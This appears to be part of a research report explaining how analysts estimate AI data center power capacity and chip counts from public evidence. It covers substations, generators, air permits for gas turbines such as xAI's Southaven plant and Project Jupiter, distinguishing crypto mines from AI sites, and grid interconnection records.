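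Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, the MVA figure is only slightly higher than the megawatts delivered. An image shows how many transformers a substation has and roughly how big they are, but analysts usually have to get the ratings from a document or a similar transformer elsewhere. They also need to distinguish substations from switchyards. The Federation of American Scientists explains that switchyards look similar but reroute power without changing its voltage and generally have no transformers.

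The ratings add up to more than the load because the owner wants the site to survive a failure. The engineering firm behind Salas O’Brien's *Data Center Substation* designed a 672 MVA substation for two data centers in Indiana, with 12 transformers of 56 MVA each. How much of this the owner can use depends on the layout. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data center design considerations* covers three:

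- **N+1** has one spare unit. With 11 of the 12 transformers in use, the substation could supply 616 MVA.
- **3M2**, or "three make two", has three systems, any two of which can carry the load. That would leave 448 MVA.
- **2N** duplicates everything, so only half of the total, 336 MVA, is usable.

Salas O'Brien describes its design as having "Nx2 reliability", so 336 MVA is probably closest to the intended load. Adding up the capacity of all the transformers would give twice that figure.

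Transform
er ratings can also understate the load a substation can carry. A design manual from the US Army Corps of Engineers gives the example of a substation whose peak load grows from 15 MVA to 26.3 MVA over 25 years. The engineers start with two 7.5 MVA transformers, add cooling fans in the eleventh year and install a third transformer in the twentieth. With fans, each transformer can carry 10.5 MVA, and the manual allows a further 13% at peak, for a total of 35.6 MVA. The transformers are 74% loaded at the end of the period, but the load exceeds the 22.5 MVA total of their original ratings. An upper limit based on those ratings would be wrong, so fans on the transformers are worth looking for too.

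Power lines give a cruder limit. The capacity of a three-phase line is √3 × voltage × current. At 1,000 amperes, a plausible figure for a common type of wire, a 138 kV circuit carries about 240 MVA and a 230 kV circuit about 400 MVA. The Indiana substation has two 138 kV connections, which together would carry about 480 MVA at that current. This is another sign that the owner doesn't plan to use all 672 MVA.

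Voltage alone isn't enough to estimate a site's power capacity. Lockwood notes that a 230 kV transmission line feeds Microsoft's Fairwater site in Georgia, where Epoch AI estimates 636 MW of IT power. One circuit at 1,000 amperes could not supply that much, so the site must have more circuits or heavier wires, unless the estimate is wrong.

Documents about new transmission lines can be more precise. For the planned fifth building at one campus, Epoch AI used a construction notice for a line that would add 100 MW to the site. It assumed that all of this power was for the new building, divided it by a PUE of 1.2, and projected an extra 83 MW of IT power.

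Substations often appear before the servers they will supply. In September 2025, Fairwater's second building had a finished substation but was still at the foundation stage, and workers had started a substation for the third. The transformers on a growing campus may therefore be a better guide to next year's capacity than to this year's. At Council Bluffs, notches in the cleared ground showed where substations for two more buildings would fit.

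If a site has its own power plant, such as gas turbines that supply the buildings directly, the substation can be much smaller than the load, or absent at first. Researchers then have to add the plant's usable output to the capacity of the grid connection, unless one is a backup for the other.

### Backup generators and batteries

Backup generators are often the easiest electrical equipment to count. If the owner wants to keep the whole site running through a blackout, the generators' combined output must at least match the facility's peak power. Spare generators raise that total further, so it is an upper limit on peak power.

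For the first building in Omaha, for example, NDEE lists 34 large generators and seven smaller ones. The smaller ones are numbered in parallel with the seven cooling towers, so they probably power the cooling system. If the large ones supply 3 MW each, a common size at other sites, they total 102 MW. That is somewhat more than the 95 MW of facility power that Epoch AI's estimate implies, even without the smaller generators. The air permit has better evidence of the generators' actual size.

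The same count can give far too low an estimate at a newer site. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. This is probably because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, so the owner may back up only the cooling, storage and network equipment. In that case, the generators give only a lower limit on the site's power capacity. If they could supply only a fraction of the power estimated from the cooling units, the owner is probably not backing up the whole site.

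Batteries are the weakest evidence. Those that keep servers running until the generators start are often indoors. Larger ones stand outside in rows of containers, but the number of containers mainly indicates how much energy they store. A container that holds 4 megawatt-hours could supply 4 MW for one hour or 1 MW for four, depending on its power electronics. Even if the power rating is known, its meaning depends on what the batteries are for. If they only smooth out sudden swings in the servers' demand, their rating can be far below the site's total load and gives only a lower limit on it. If they also store electricity to sell to the grid, their rating may have little to do with the data center.

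## Telling AI sites from cloud sites and crypto mines, and inferring the chips inside

Researchers can also infer a building's type from the equipment around it. Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They also help rule out factories, which may have cooling units and a substation but are less likely to have long rows of identical backup generators. However, the Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve a neighbor instead.

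The test works best on large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which stand out on a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits inside a 12-meter container. Even among large sites, a classifier that finds every data center may also flag buildings that aren't data centers.

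### AI or ordinary cloud

A cloud data center that runs websites, storage and business software has the same three features. An AI site differs mainly in needing more cooling for its floor area. Each building at Stargate Abilene has about 103 MW of IT power and 45,000 square meters of floor, or 2.3 kW per square meter. With ordinary racks at the same spacing, it would use roughly a tenth of that. The gap is growing. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks draw between 190 and 230 kW each, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026).

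Cooling per floor area can produce both false positives and false negatives. A multi-story cloud building can look dense from above because its roof covers several floors of servers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, so they look like poor candidates for AI sites, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks use more power.

A building's design is good evidence of which company owns it but weaker evidence of what it is used for, since the same shell can hold AI chips or ordinary servers. The building's age helps a little in judging its use. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 to focus on sites optimized for AI.

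The best evidence is a document or statement that names the chips at a particular site, but few sites have one. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) inventoried 9,946 data centers worldwide. They found some public evidence of AI use at 451, of which only 181 met their standard for confirmation. They left the other sites unresolved instead of labeling them non-AI, because owners may not have disclosed AI use.

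Xie and colleagues then trained a model on the confirmed sites, using features such as power capacity, rack density and type of cooling, and turned its results into simple rules. They tested each rule on companies that the model had not seen and calculated its enrichment:

enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among those the rule selects / share in the whole test sample

If 10% of the test sites were confirmed AI sites and a rule selected a group in which 30% were, its enrichment would be 3. The rule would help decide where to look next, but most of the sites it selected would still lack confirmation. Xie and colleagues therefore describe the model as a screen rather than a yes-or-no classifier. The model also has a bias that is hard to remove, because it learned from AI sites with good public evidence, and secretive owners may build differently.

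Other researchers buy the classification. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's effects on the power system, uses labels from the data company Aterio, which sorts data centers by their main use. In one analysis, the study treats a utility as affected by AI if its territory contains at least one AI data center, so a single wrong label could put a whole utility in the wrong group.

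### Cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines are easy to confuse with AI sites because they also pack a lot of computing into a small area and need a large power supply. Their machines make trillions of guesses per second at a mathematical puzzle, and the operator earns new coins for solving it.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines and found the maximum demand of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. That is about half the facility power of all the sites in Epoch AI's database in late 2026, so mistaking mines for AI sites could badly distort a national total. The count is old and incomplete. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines, and it discontinued the mandatory survey that would have filled the gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency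 Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as something the federal government could do.

Mine owners care mostly about cheap electricity. Many put their machines in containers, which they can move if electricity prices rise, or in simple sheds cooled by outside air. Some build next to underused power plants. They have little reason to buy backup generators, because an outage only costs them the coins they would have earned. Many mines also shut down deliberately. In Texas, they are major participants in a program under which large customers agreed to cut up to 1,530 MW when demand peaks, and miners elsewhere use less power when wholesale prices are high. An AI company with users waiting for answers has much less freedom to cut its power use.

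Some crypto mines and AI sites are exceptions. The thermal imaging company SatVu (2025) published a satellite image showing heat from rooftop chillers and transformers at a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image showed which parts of the site were running, but an AI data center could produce a similar pattern. Some of the largest AI sites have backup power for far less than their full load, so a lack of generators doesn't prove that a site is a mine.

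In electricity data, a load that repeatedly falls when power gets expensive is better evidence of a crypto mine than a high, flat load or a sudden drop. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that data centers, mines and refrigerated buildings all have a high, flat load. Sudden drops occur at both mines and data centers. Mughees and colleagues list 26 events in Texas between 2023 and 2025 in which voltage disturbances cut more than 100 MW of load at crypto facilities, and in July 2024 about 1,500 MW of data center load in Virginia left the grid after a fault, as the sites switched to backup power. Detecting a response to prices requires hourly data for the individual customer, which is rarely public.

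| Sign | What it suggests | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling units, generators and a substation | Data center | Good above about 10 MW, poor below |
| A lot of cooling for the floor area | AI | Fair, but misses Amazon's standard buildings |
| Familiar company design | A particular owner | Good for the owner, weak for the use |
| Statement naming chips at the site | AI | Very good once the chips are installed |
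| Containers or sheds with few generators | Mine | Fair, with exceptions on both sides |
| Load that falls when prices rise | Mine | Good, but the data are hard to get |
| Heat from cooling units | A site in use | Good for activity, no help with its purpose |

The most reliable signs come from text or meter data, so images alone often can't settle what a site is for.

### Lake Mariner: an AI campus beside a mine

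Mines whose owners are moving into AI are the hardest to classify, because one substation may supply both mining and AI computing. Lake Mariner, beside a retired coal plant on the New York shore of Lake Ontario, is one example. Its developer, TeraWulf, began in crypto mining and now leases space to AI companies, according to Latitude Media's *How AI neoclouds are reshaping the grid*.

At the end of September 2025, TeraWulf said its Lake Mariner site had 245 MW of bitcoin mining and 22.5 MW of high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, a database entry from July 2026, uses this statement to separate the two uses. Counting the whole site as AI would have overstated its AI capacity by a factor of about 12.

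Satellite images then showed the AI part growing. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* follows three halls leased by Fluidstack, a company that develops and rents out AI computing. On March 2, 2026, the first hall had a finished shell and cooling equipment. The second was under construction but already had 17 cooling units on its roof, and the outline of the third was visible on the ground. By July 23, workers were installing a row of backup generators along the east side of the second hall and were halfway through putting coolers on the third.

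The generators are the most telling change, because a mine would have little use for them. But the images did not show which chips were inside. Data Center Richness reports in *Inside an Accelerated AI Data Center Project* that Schneider Electric and its subsidiary Motivair had delivered more than $290 million of equipment to the campus, including liquid cooling. The liquid cooling fits dense AI racks, but it is only weak evidence because some mines use it too.

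Lake Mariner is easier to follow than some conversions because TeraWulf put up new buildings for AI. If an owner refits an old mining shed instead, new cooling units and generators may be the only visible changes.

### From megawatts to chips

Once researchers have decided that a site is for AI and estimated its IT power from cooling equipment or documents, they can estimate the number of chips:

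chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power of the AI chip alone. The two overheads are multipliers that account for the rest of the server and for other IT equipment. Their combined value is 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Epoch AI calculates a separate server overhead for other Nvidia chips from their data sheets. For chips from other companies, such as Google's TPUs, it uses the combined 1.74, so those counts are less certain.

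Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and holds the B200 chips that Nvidia puts in its GB200 servers, which use up to 1,200 watts each:

100,000,000 / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100, so the site has about 121,000 H100e. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings at Abilene, which works out to 124,000 H100e per 100 MW.

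If the chips were actually H100s, at 700 watts each, the same formula would give 82,000 chips and therefore 82,000 H100e. The site would have many more chips but about a third less computing capacity. Google's chips cover a wider range. Epoch AI estimated that a 79 MW Google building that opened in April 2024 had 40,000 H100e, while the first Fluidstack hall at Lake Mariner, with newer TPU v7 chips, has 59,000 H100e from only 42 MW. Scaled to 100 MW, the four cases look like this:

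| Chips at the site | Basis | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chips in early 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate for one building | 51,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Formula with an overhead of 1.74 | 82,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | Formula with an overhead of 1.74 | 121,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | Epoch AI's estimate for Lake Mariner | 140,000 |

With the wrong chip, an estimate could be off by almost a factor of three even if the power figure were perfect.

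Epoch AI's projections for Lake Mariner changed a lot for this reason. In July 2026 it expected the second and third Fluidstack halls to add 336 MW and 916,000 H100e. In August it still expected 336 MW but only 468,000 H100e. The July figures implied about twice as much computing per megawatt as in the first hall, presumably because Epoch AI expected newer chips. The August figures use the first hall's computing per megawatt for all three halls.

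### Inferring the type of chip

Owners sometimes disclose which chips they use. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the chips from its estimates of what the owner has been buying, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data center that started running in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7. For a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

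This should work better for a company's whole fleet than for a single building. If a company bought equal numbers of two chips, a half-and-half mix is a sensible guess for its fleet, but any one building may contain only one type. The reasoning can also become circular, because some of Epoch AI's ownership figures, such as those for xAI, come from Epoch AI's own analysis of data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on that analysis to avoid this.

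Images occasionally help identify the chips. Some later buildings at Abilene have the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI inferred that they hold the same number of servers, each using a little more power. That fits Nvidia's B300, a chip whose sales were rising at the time. The chillers alone could not have identified the B300, since an owner might also install larger ones for a bigger safety margin.

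Even a disclosed chip count can be misread. One GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so confusing them causes a twofold error. In Epoch AI's experience, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s. Performance estimates can also be doubled by mistake, because Nvidia's data sheets normally list performance "with sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations and doesn't apply to most uses.

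### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company using the chips can all be different. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI therefore records each site's chip owner and user separately, and marks each as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". One version of its database covered 96 sites and listed a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, including speculative cases.

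At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf develops the site, Fluidstack leases three halls, and a company called AI XPV Platform owns the chips, which Anthropic probably uses. Converge Digest describes AI XPV Platform as a debt-financing vehicle associated with Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, with an initial $35 billion to expand Anthropic's hardware. Epoch AI listed Fluidstack as the owner in July and changed this in August. Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases two other halls on the campus, so the site has more than one user.

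Epoch AI marks Anthropic as a "likely" user of Lake Mariner because Anthropic and Fluidstack had announced a partnership that included data centers in New York, and the trade publication DCD had suggested that Fluidstack would install Google's TPUs at the site. Lockwood calls Anthropic's link to Lake Mariner only "speculated". He marks its link to River Bend, a Fluidstack project in Louisiana, as "confirmed" because Anthropic was part of the partnership announced for that project. "Likely" seems fair for Lake Mariner, since the developer, the state and the type of chip all match, but a statement naming Anthropic at the site would be much stronger evidence.

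### Training or inference

Training creates or improves an AI model, while inference runs a finished model for its users. The building rarely shows which of the two a data center is used for. Many sites can do both, and Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers experiments, training and deployment.

Location is a weak clue to whether a campus is used for training or inference. Epoch AI notes that the delay in sending data matters little for running language models, so a remote campus could be used for either. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on AI and the power grid, considers two possible futures for inference. It could spread to many small urban sites to cut delays, or it could stay on the big training campuses because the data are already there. If it stays, remote sites will do a lot of inference.

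Electricity use is more informative. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so the load is fairly steady from hour to hour. But when the chips pause to exchange results or save a copy of the model, a site's power can fall to 20–25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as fast, according to Mughees and colleagues. Inference load has less regular bursts, and it rises and falls with user demand in daily and weekly cycles.

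An outsider would need very detailed measurements to use this, and batteries can smooth out the fast changes before they reach the grid. A site that mixes the two kinds of work would be even harder to classify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if a government were trying to hide it. They consider it more feasible if inspectors also get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then match known tasks to their power patterns. For a typical commercial site, researchers have to rely on what the companies say about its use, and that use may change after the site opens.

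## Air permits for generators and gas turbines

Data centers normally need an air permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and a site with its own gas plant needs one for that too. In the United States, a state environment department usually issues the permit, although some local governments issue their own, as Shelby County does for Memphis. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for ensuring that states follow national rules, but Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that, according to an EPA spokesperson, the agency doesn't approve individual turbines.

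The applicant has to estimate the site's pollution, and for that it needs a list of equipment. For each type of engine, the calculation is roughly:

annual emissions = emissions per hour × hours per year × number of engines

An application usually gives the number, make and rating of the engines, the hours they may run and the tons of each pollutant they may emit. Epoch AI has also found the number of planned buildings and the facility owner in these files. The owner's name may be unfamiliar. For example, Acoma, LLC filed the first applications for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus tied to Oracle and OpenAI.

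The annual operating hours assumed in a permit application help show what the engines are for. Applicants normally assume at most a few hundred hours for emergency generators, but up to all 8,760 for a plant that powers the site every day.

Permit applications can also precede a project's announcement. Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

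### From a generator list to a capacity estimate

To estimate a building's power capacity from its backup generators, add up their ratings, leave out the spares and divide by the peak PUE. Suppose an application lists 44 diesel generators of 3 MW each for one building, and the site plan shows four groups of 11, each with one spare:

(44 − 4) × 3 MW = 120 MW of facility power

120 MW / 1.4 ≈ 86 MW of IT power

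With a peak PUE of 1.2, the estimate would be 100 MW. Counting the spares would raise either estimate by 10%. If the documents don't identify the spares, it is best to give a range, calculated with and without them.

A known building with the same design provides a better ratio. The Microsoft halls described in the first section have about 1.25 MW of generators for every megawatt of IT power. If the 44 generators belonged to a building of that design, the ratio would imply about 106 MW of IT power.

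Permit applications sometimes rate a generator by its engine's mechanical power instead of its electrical output. A 4,400-horsepower diesel engine delivers about 3.3 MW at the shaft, which becomes perhaps 3.1 MW of electricity. A list for a whole campus may also include generators for buildings that won't open for years.

This method assumes that the owner backs up the entire building. Owners of the largest AI sites increasingly don't, partly because a training run can stop and resume, as discussed above, and partly because some sites have their own power plants. For example, Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells would replace both the gas turbines and the diesel generators planned for Project Jupiter, so a campus with up to 2,450 MW of generating capacity would have no diesel generators to count.

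Batteries can also supply part of a site's backup power, but an air permit doesn't list them as emission sources because they burn nothing. At Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, the utility can cut 50 to 80% of the site's demand for two to four hours, perhaps four or five times a year, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The site then relies on gas turbines and Tesla batteries. Its permit covers 15 turbines totaling about 247 MW, while its computing load is more than 300 MW, so treating the turbines as full backup would underestimate the site's computing load. The batteries are also hard to count by other means. Measured AI reports more than 240 units, but Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts only 119 in satellite images.

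### Gas plants and the 250-ton threshold

US rules treat a plant as a major source if it could emit more than a certain amount of a pollutant each year. For the New Mexico turbines, the threshold was 250 tons (US permits use short tons, of 907 kg). The threshold is lower for some kinds of plants and in areas that already fail air quality standards. For gas turbines, the pollutant to watch is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog.

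A major source has to install the best available pollution controls and go through a more demanding review. Applicants can avoid this by accepting a legal limit on emissions just below the threshold. An applicant that requests 249 tons probably based the figure more on the threshold than on the equipment.

Builders have a strong incentive to stay below the major-source threshold. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, is building a New Jersey data center for Microsoft with a 400 MW power plant. Cleanview expects that if the project's developer can't get a minor-source permit, a major-source permit would take years, if the state issued one at all. But the delay depends on the state. Mississippi issued xAI a major-source permit for 41 turbines in March 2026, and Floodlight dates the application to January.

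It is tempting to estimate a plant's capacity from its emissions, since the tonnage is often the figure that news reports repeat. For NOx, this works only if the pollution controls are known:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Possible NOx (tons a year) | Tons per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 15 permitted turbines | 247 | 87 | 0.35 |
| Southaven, 41 permitted turbines | 1,240 | 423 | 0.34 |
| Southaven, first 27 temporary turbines | 495 | 1,733 | 3.5 |
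| Project Jupiter, fuel cells | 2,450 | 37 | 0.015 |

The first two plants have almost the same ratio because their permits set the same limit on NOx in the exhaust. Most of the temporary turbines at Southaven, the Mississippi site that powers xAI's newer data centers, lack the catalytic equipment needed to meet that limit. An expert for the people suing xAI estimated the 1,733 tons, so that row is less certain. Applying the ratio for the permitted turbines to Project Jupiter's 37 tons would give about 110 MW, which is too small by a factor of more than 20.

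Carbon dioxide is a better guide, because it depends mainly on how much gas the plant burns, and these controls don't remove it. A simple gas turbine with an efficiency of 35% emits about 0.57 tons per megawatt-hour. The application for the 41 Southaven turbines gives greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 6,410,729 tons of carbon dioxide a year. If the plant ran constantly:

6,410,729 / (0.57 × 8,760) ≈ 1,284 MW

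This is within 4% of the turbines' combined rating. The estimate would be too low for a plant whose application assumed fewer hours.

### Project Jupiter

In November 2025, the New Mexico Environment Department received separate applications for two gas plants at Project Jupiter, the East Microgrid and the West Microgrid, each with its own local network. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the applicant requested NOx limits of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 tons for West. Each limit was just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source, but together they came to almost 499 tons. The campus would therefore have been a major source if the department had treated it as a single source.

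In December the department told the applicant that the files were incomplete. It found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that the requested limits were too close to the threshold to be enforceable. If the department was right, and if emissions rise in proportion to output, East would have reached its limit at 48% of its potential annual output and West at 64%. That would be a problem for a data center that needs power around the clock, unless many of the turbines were spares. A capacity estimate based only on the turbines' ratings would not account for this limit.

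The West application's equipment list was also provisional, with 34 turbines from two manufacturers in a mix "depending on availability for purchase". The turbines would total about 1 GW at around 30 MW each, a typical size for the models named. A researcher who found only this application would have missed the East plant.

The department accepted the applications as complete in January 2026. In March it postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plan to amend the files. On April 27, Oracle withdrew both turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. The new plan has a single microgrid and is expected to emit 37 tons of NOx a year, far below the threshold.

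The fuel cells would still emit a lot of carbon dioxide. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports a projection of 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or 0.47 tons per megawatt-hour if all 2.45 GW ran constantly. Fuel cells generate more electricity than simple turbines from the same gas, so the figure is consistent with a plant of the announced size running almost all the time.

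Public comment on the new application opened in June, according to Oracle (2026). The process later stopped, then resumed in September when the state Supreme Court rejected two challenges, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The emissions figures also kept changing. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that staff noticed some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling.

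In November the state and the developers asked to delay the hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that by then the campus had buildings that were finished but had no power. A photograph with the article shows crews working near the cooling equipment. Estimating the site's capacity by counting coolers would therefore have overstated what it could run at the time.

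An air permit alone would not change that. The fuel cells need a new gas pipeline, and in March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, while Oracle told investors in June 2026 to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

### The Memphis and Southaven turbines

xAI installed turbines at its data centers before it had permits for them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had a photographer fly over Colossus 1 with a handheld thermal camera. The images showed more than 30 of the turbines mentioned in the first section running without permits. Local officials said at first that no permits were needed, but in July they issued one for 15 turbines. By May 2026 the site had more grid power, and Cleanview could see only 12 turbines. A map that assumed the permitted 15 would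 have shown far too few turbines for spring 2025 and somewhat too many for a year later.

xAI did something similar on a larger scale in Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line. It bought the site of a former power plant there and brought in turbines on trailers to supply Colossus 2. Estimates of their number rose quickly. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives the initial number as 18, and a legal complaint by the civil rights organization NAACP (2026) describes 27 installed by December.

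| Date | Turbines | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Route Fifty |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP |
| April 2026 | 33 | The groups suing xAI |
| Soon afterwards | 46 | Mississippi's regulator |
| May 15, 2026 | 57 | The NAACP's expert |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 59 | xAI, in a court declaration |

Cleanview's count matched the figure xAI gave a month later. The turbines are large and stand in the open, so they are easier to count than equipment on a crowded roof. But the count goes out of date within weeks, and the groups suing xAI apparently missed 13 turbines in April.

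On March 11, 2026, Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines at the site. Cleanview lists three models:

17 × 16.5 MW + 16 × 35 MW + 8 × 50 MW ≈ 1,240 MW

If two of the largest turbines were out of service, about 1,140 MW would remain, enough for 815 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Hot weather would lower that figure because turbines produce less power and cooling uses more. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power at the end of November, well above what this plant could support, so either the site needs another power supply or the estimate is too high.

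None of the permanent turbines were in place in mid-May. The 59 turbines on the site were a separate, temporary fleet with about 1.3 GW of capacity. A researcher who relied on the permit alone would have got the site's capacity about right, but only by coincidence, because the permit covered different turbines. Adding the permitted capacity to that of the turbines counted in satellite images would have given 2.5 GW, about twice what was on the site.

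### Which turbines were running

In late January 2026, Floodlight reporter Evan Simon flew a thermal drone beside the Southaven plant. Fences and trees hid the site from the road, and airspace limits at a nearby park would have kept the drone below the treetops, so he took off from a resident's garden across the street. He told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that the exhaust stacks looked like giant burning candles.

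Three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, examined the images. Floodlight concluded that at least 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Emails between xAI's consultants and the state confirmed that there were 27 turbines, and public records showed that 18 had been in use since at least November.

The NAACP's complaint puts the 27 turbines at 495 MW or more. If the 15 hot ones were of average size, their combined capacity was about 275 MW. This is a rough figure for one moment, because the turbines differ in size and a hot stack doesn't show how much power its turbine is producing. Still, the images gave good evidence that the plant was in use, which neither a permit nor an ordinary photograph could have done.

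### The lawsuit and the exemption for mobile turbines

Outsiders had to count xAI's temporary turbines, which together could power a city, because the company had not applied for a permit for them. In July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told xAI that it didn't need one. The regulator considered the turbines mobile sources because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

EPA rejected that reasoning in a rule it issued on January 15, 2026, warning that exempting such machines could leave them without any emission standards. Mississippi replied that the rule left permitting decisions to the states and allowed xAI to continue. Because the exemption meant there was no permit application for the temporary fleet, outsiders had no official equipment list to consult, and the state's public hearing in February 2026 covered only the permanent plant.

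The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require pollution controls and impose penalties, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order against the turbines, and xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June and asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds.

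The court refused that request on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra M. Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She found that the regulator had fairly told xAI of its position, but that the court was not bound by that position. She also found that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. The court confirmed the NAACP's right to sue, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026). The case can now go forward, with possible penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

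The lawsuit has provided some of the information that a permit application would have contained. The NAACP's expert sorted the 57 turbines present in May by model, comparing aerial images with an inventory by the consultants who had worked on xAI's permit application. The expert counted 27 GE TM2500s, 14 Solar Titan 130s, 12 Mitsubishi FT8s and four others, though xAI's side classifies those four as TM2500s too. If the October ruling stands, companies will find it harder to install a plant like this without first filing an application that lists the equipment.

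## Utility filings and requests for grid connection

Even companies that start on their own turbines usually want grid power later, and asking for it creates another set of records. Years before there is any equipment to count, these records can show how much power a site will need, but they also include many projects that nobody will build.

### From request to connection

The procedure varies between utilities, but the steps are similar. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of Texas, has a formal process for "large loads", meaning sites with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes most of it:

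1. **Inquiry and request.** After asking informally about spare capacity, the developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines. It pays a fee and gives a peak demand, a start date and a schedule for reaching the peak in steps.
2. **Study.** The transmission company simulates the grid with the new load, both in normal operation and after equipment failures, and works out what it would have to build. ERCOT reviews the results.
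3. **Deposit and agreement.** The developer provides financial security, signs an interconnection agreement and tells the transmission company to start construction.
4. **Construction.** The transmission company builds the lines and substation equipment, while the developer builds the data center.
5. **Energization.** ERCOT checks that the earlier steps are complete and lets the site draw power.

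Transmission companies used to study each request separately. Many requests are for a gigawatt or more, so one new project could invalidate the studies of nearby projects and send those projects back to step 2. In June 2026 Texas approved studying projects together in batches, the first of which is called Batch Zero. A project in Batch Zero may get all the power it requested, part of it, or none until a later batch (ERCOT, 2026).

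Each stage can leave a public record, though usually not a complete one:

| Stage | Where to look | What it may show |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Emails released under public records laws | Interest in a particular place |
| Request and study | Grid operator's queue reports | Total megawatts by stage, rarely names |
| Deposit and agreement | Utility earnings reports, special contracts | Contracted megawatts, sometimes the customer |
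| Construction | Transmission plans, notices for new lines | Location and added capacity |
| Energization | Grid operator's reports | Total megawatts in use |

A special contract gives one customer terms that differ from the utility's standard rates. The utility often has to file it with the state utility commission. The commission's case file, or docket, is public except for the parts the commission keeps confidential. Utilities also file load forecasts, which may include a large data center without naming it.

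Less information is usually public about large loads waiting to connect to the grid than about power plants waiting to connect. ERCOT publishes a monthly status report on generators, but mostly gives totals for loads. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous website that turns these totals into a dataset, describes ERCOT's slide decks as the only public record. Some slides divide the total by transmission company and planned start date, which can help a little in linking requests to sites. If one company's total rises by 1,200 MW just after a county in its area approves a 1,200 MW campus, the increase may come from that campus.

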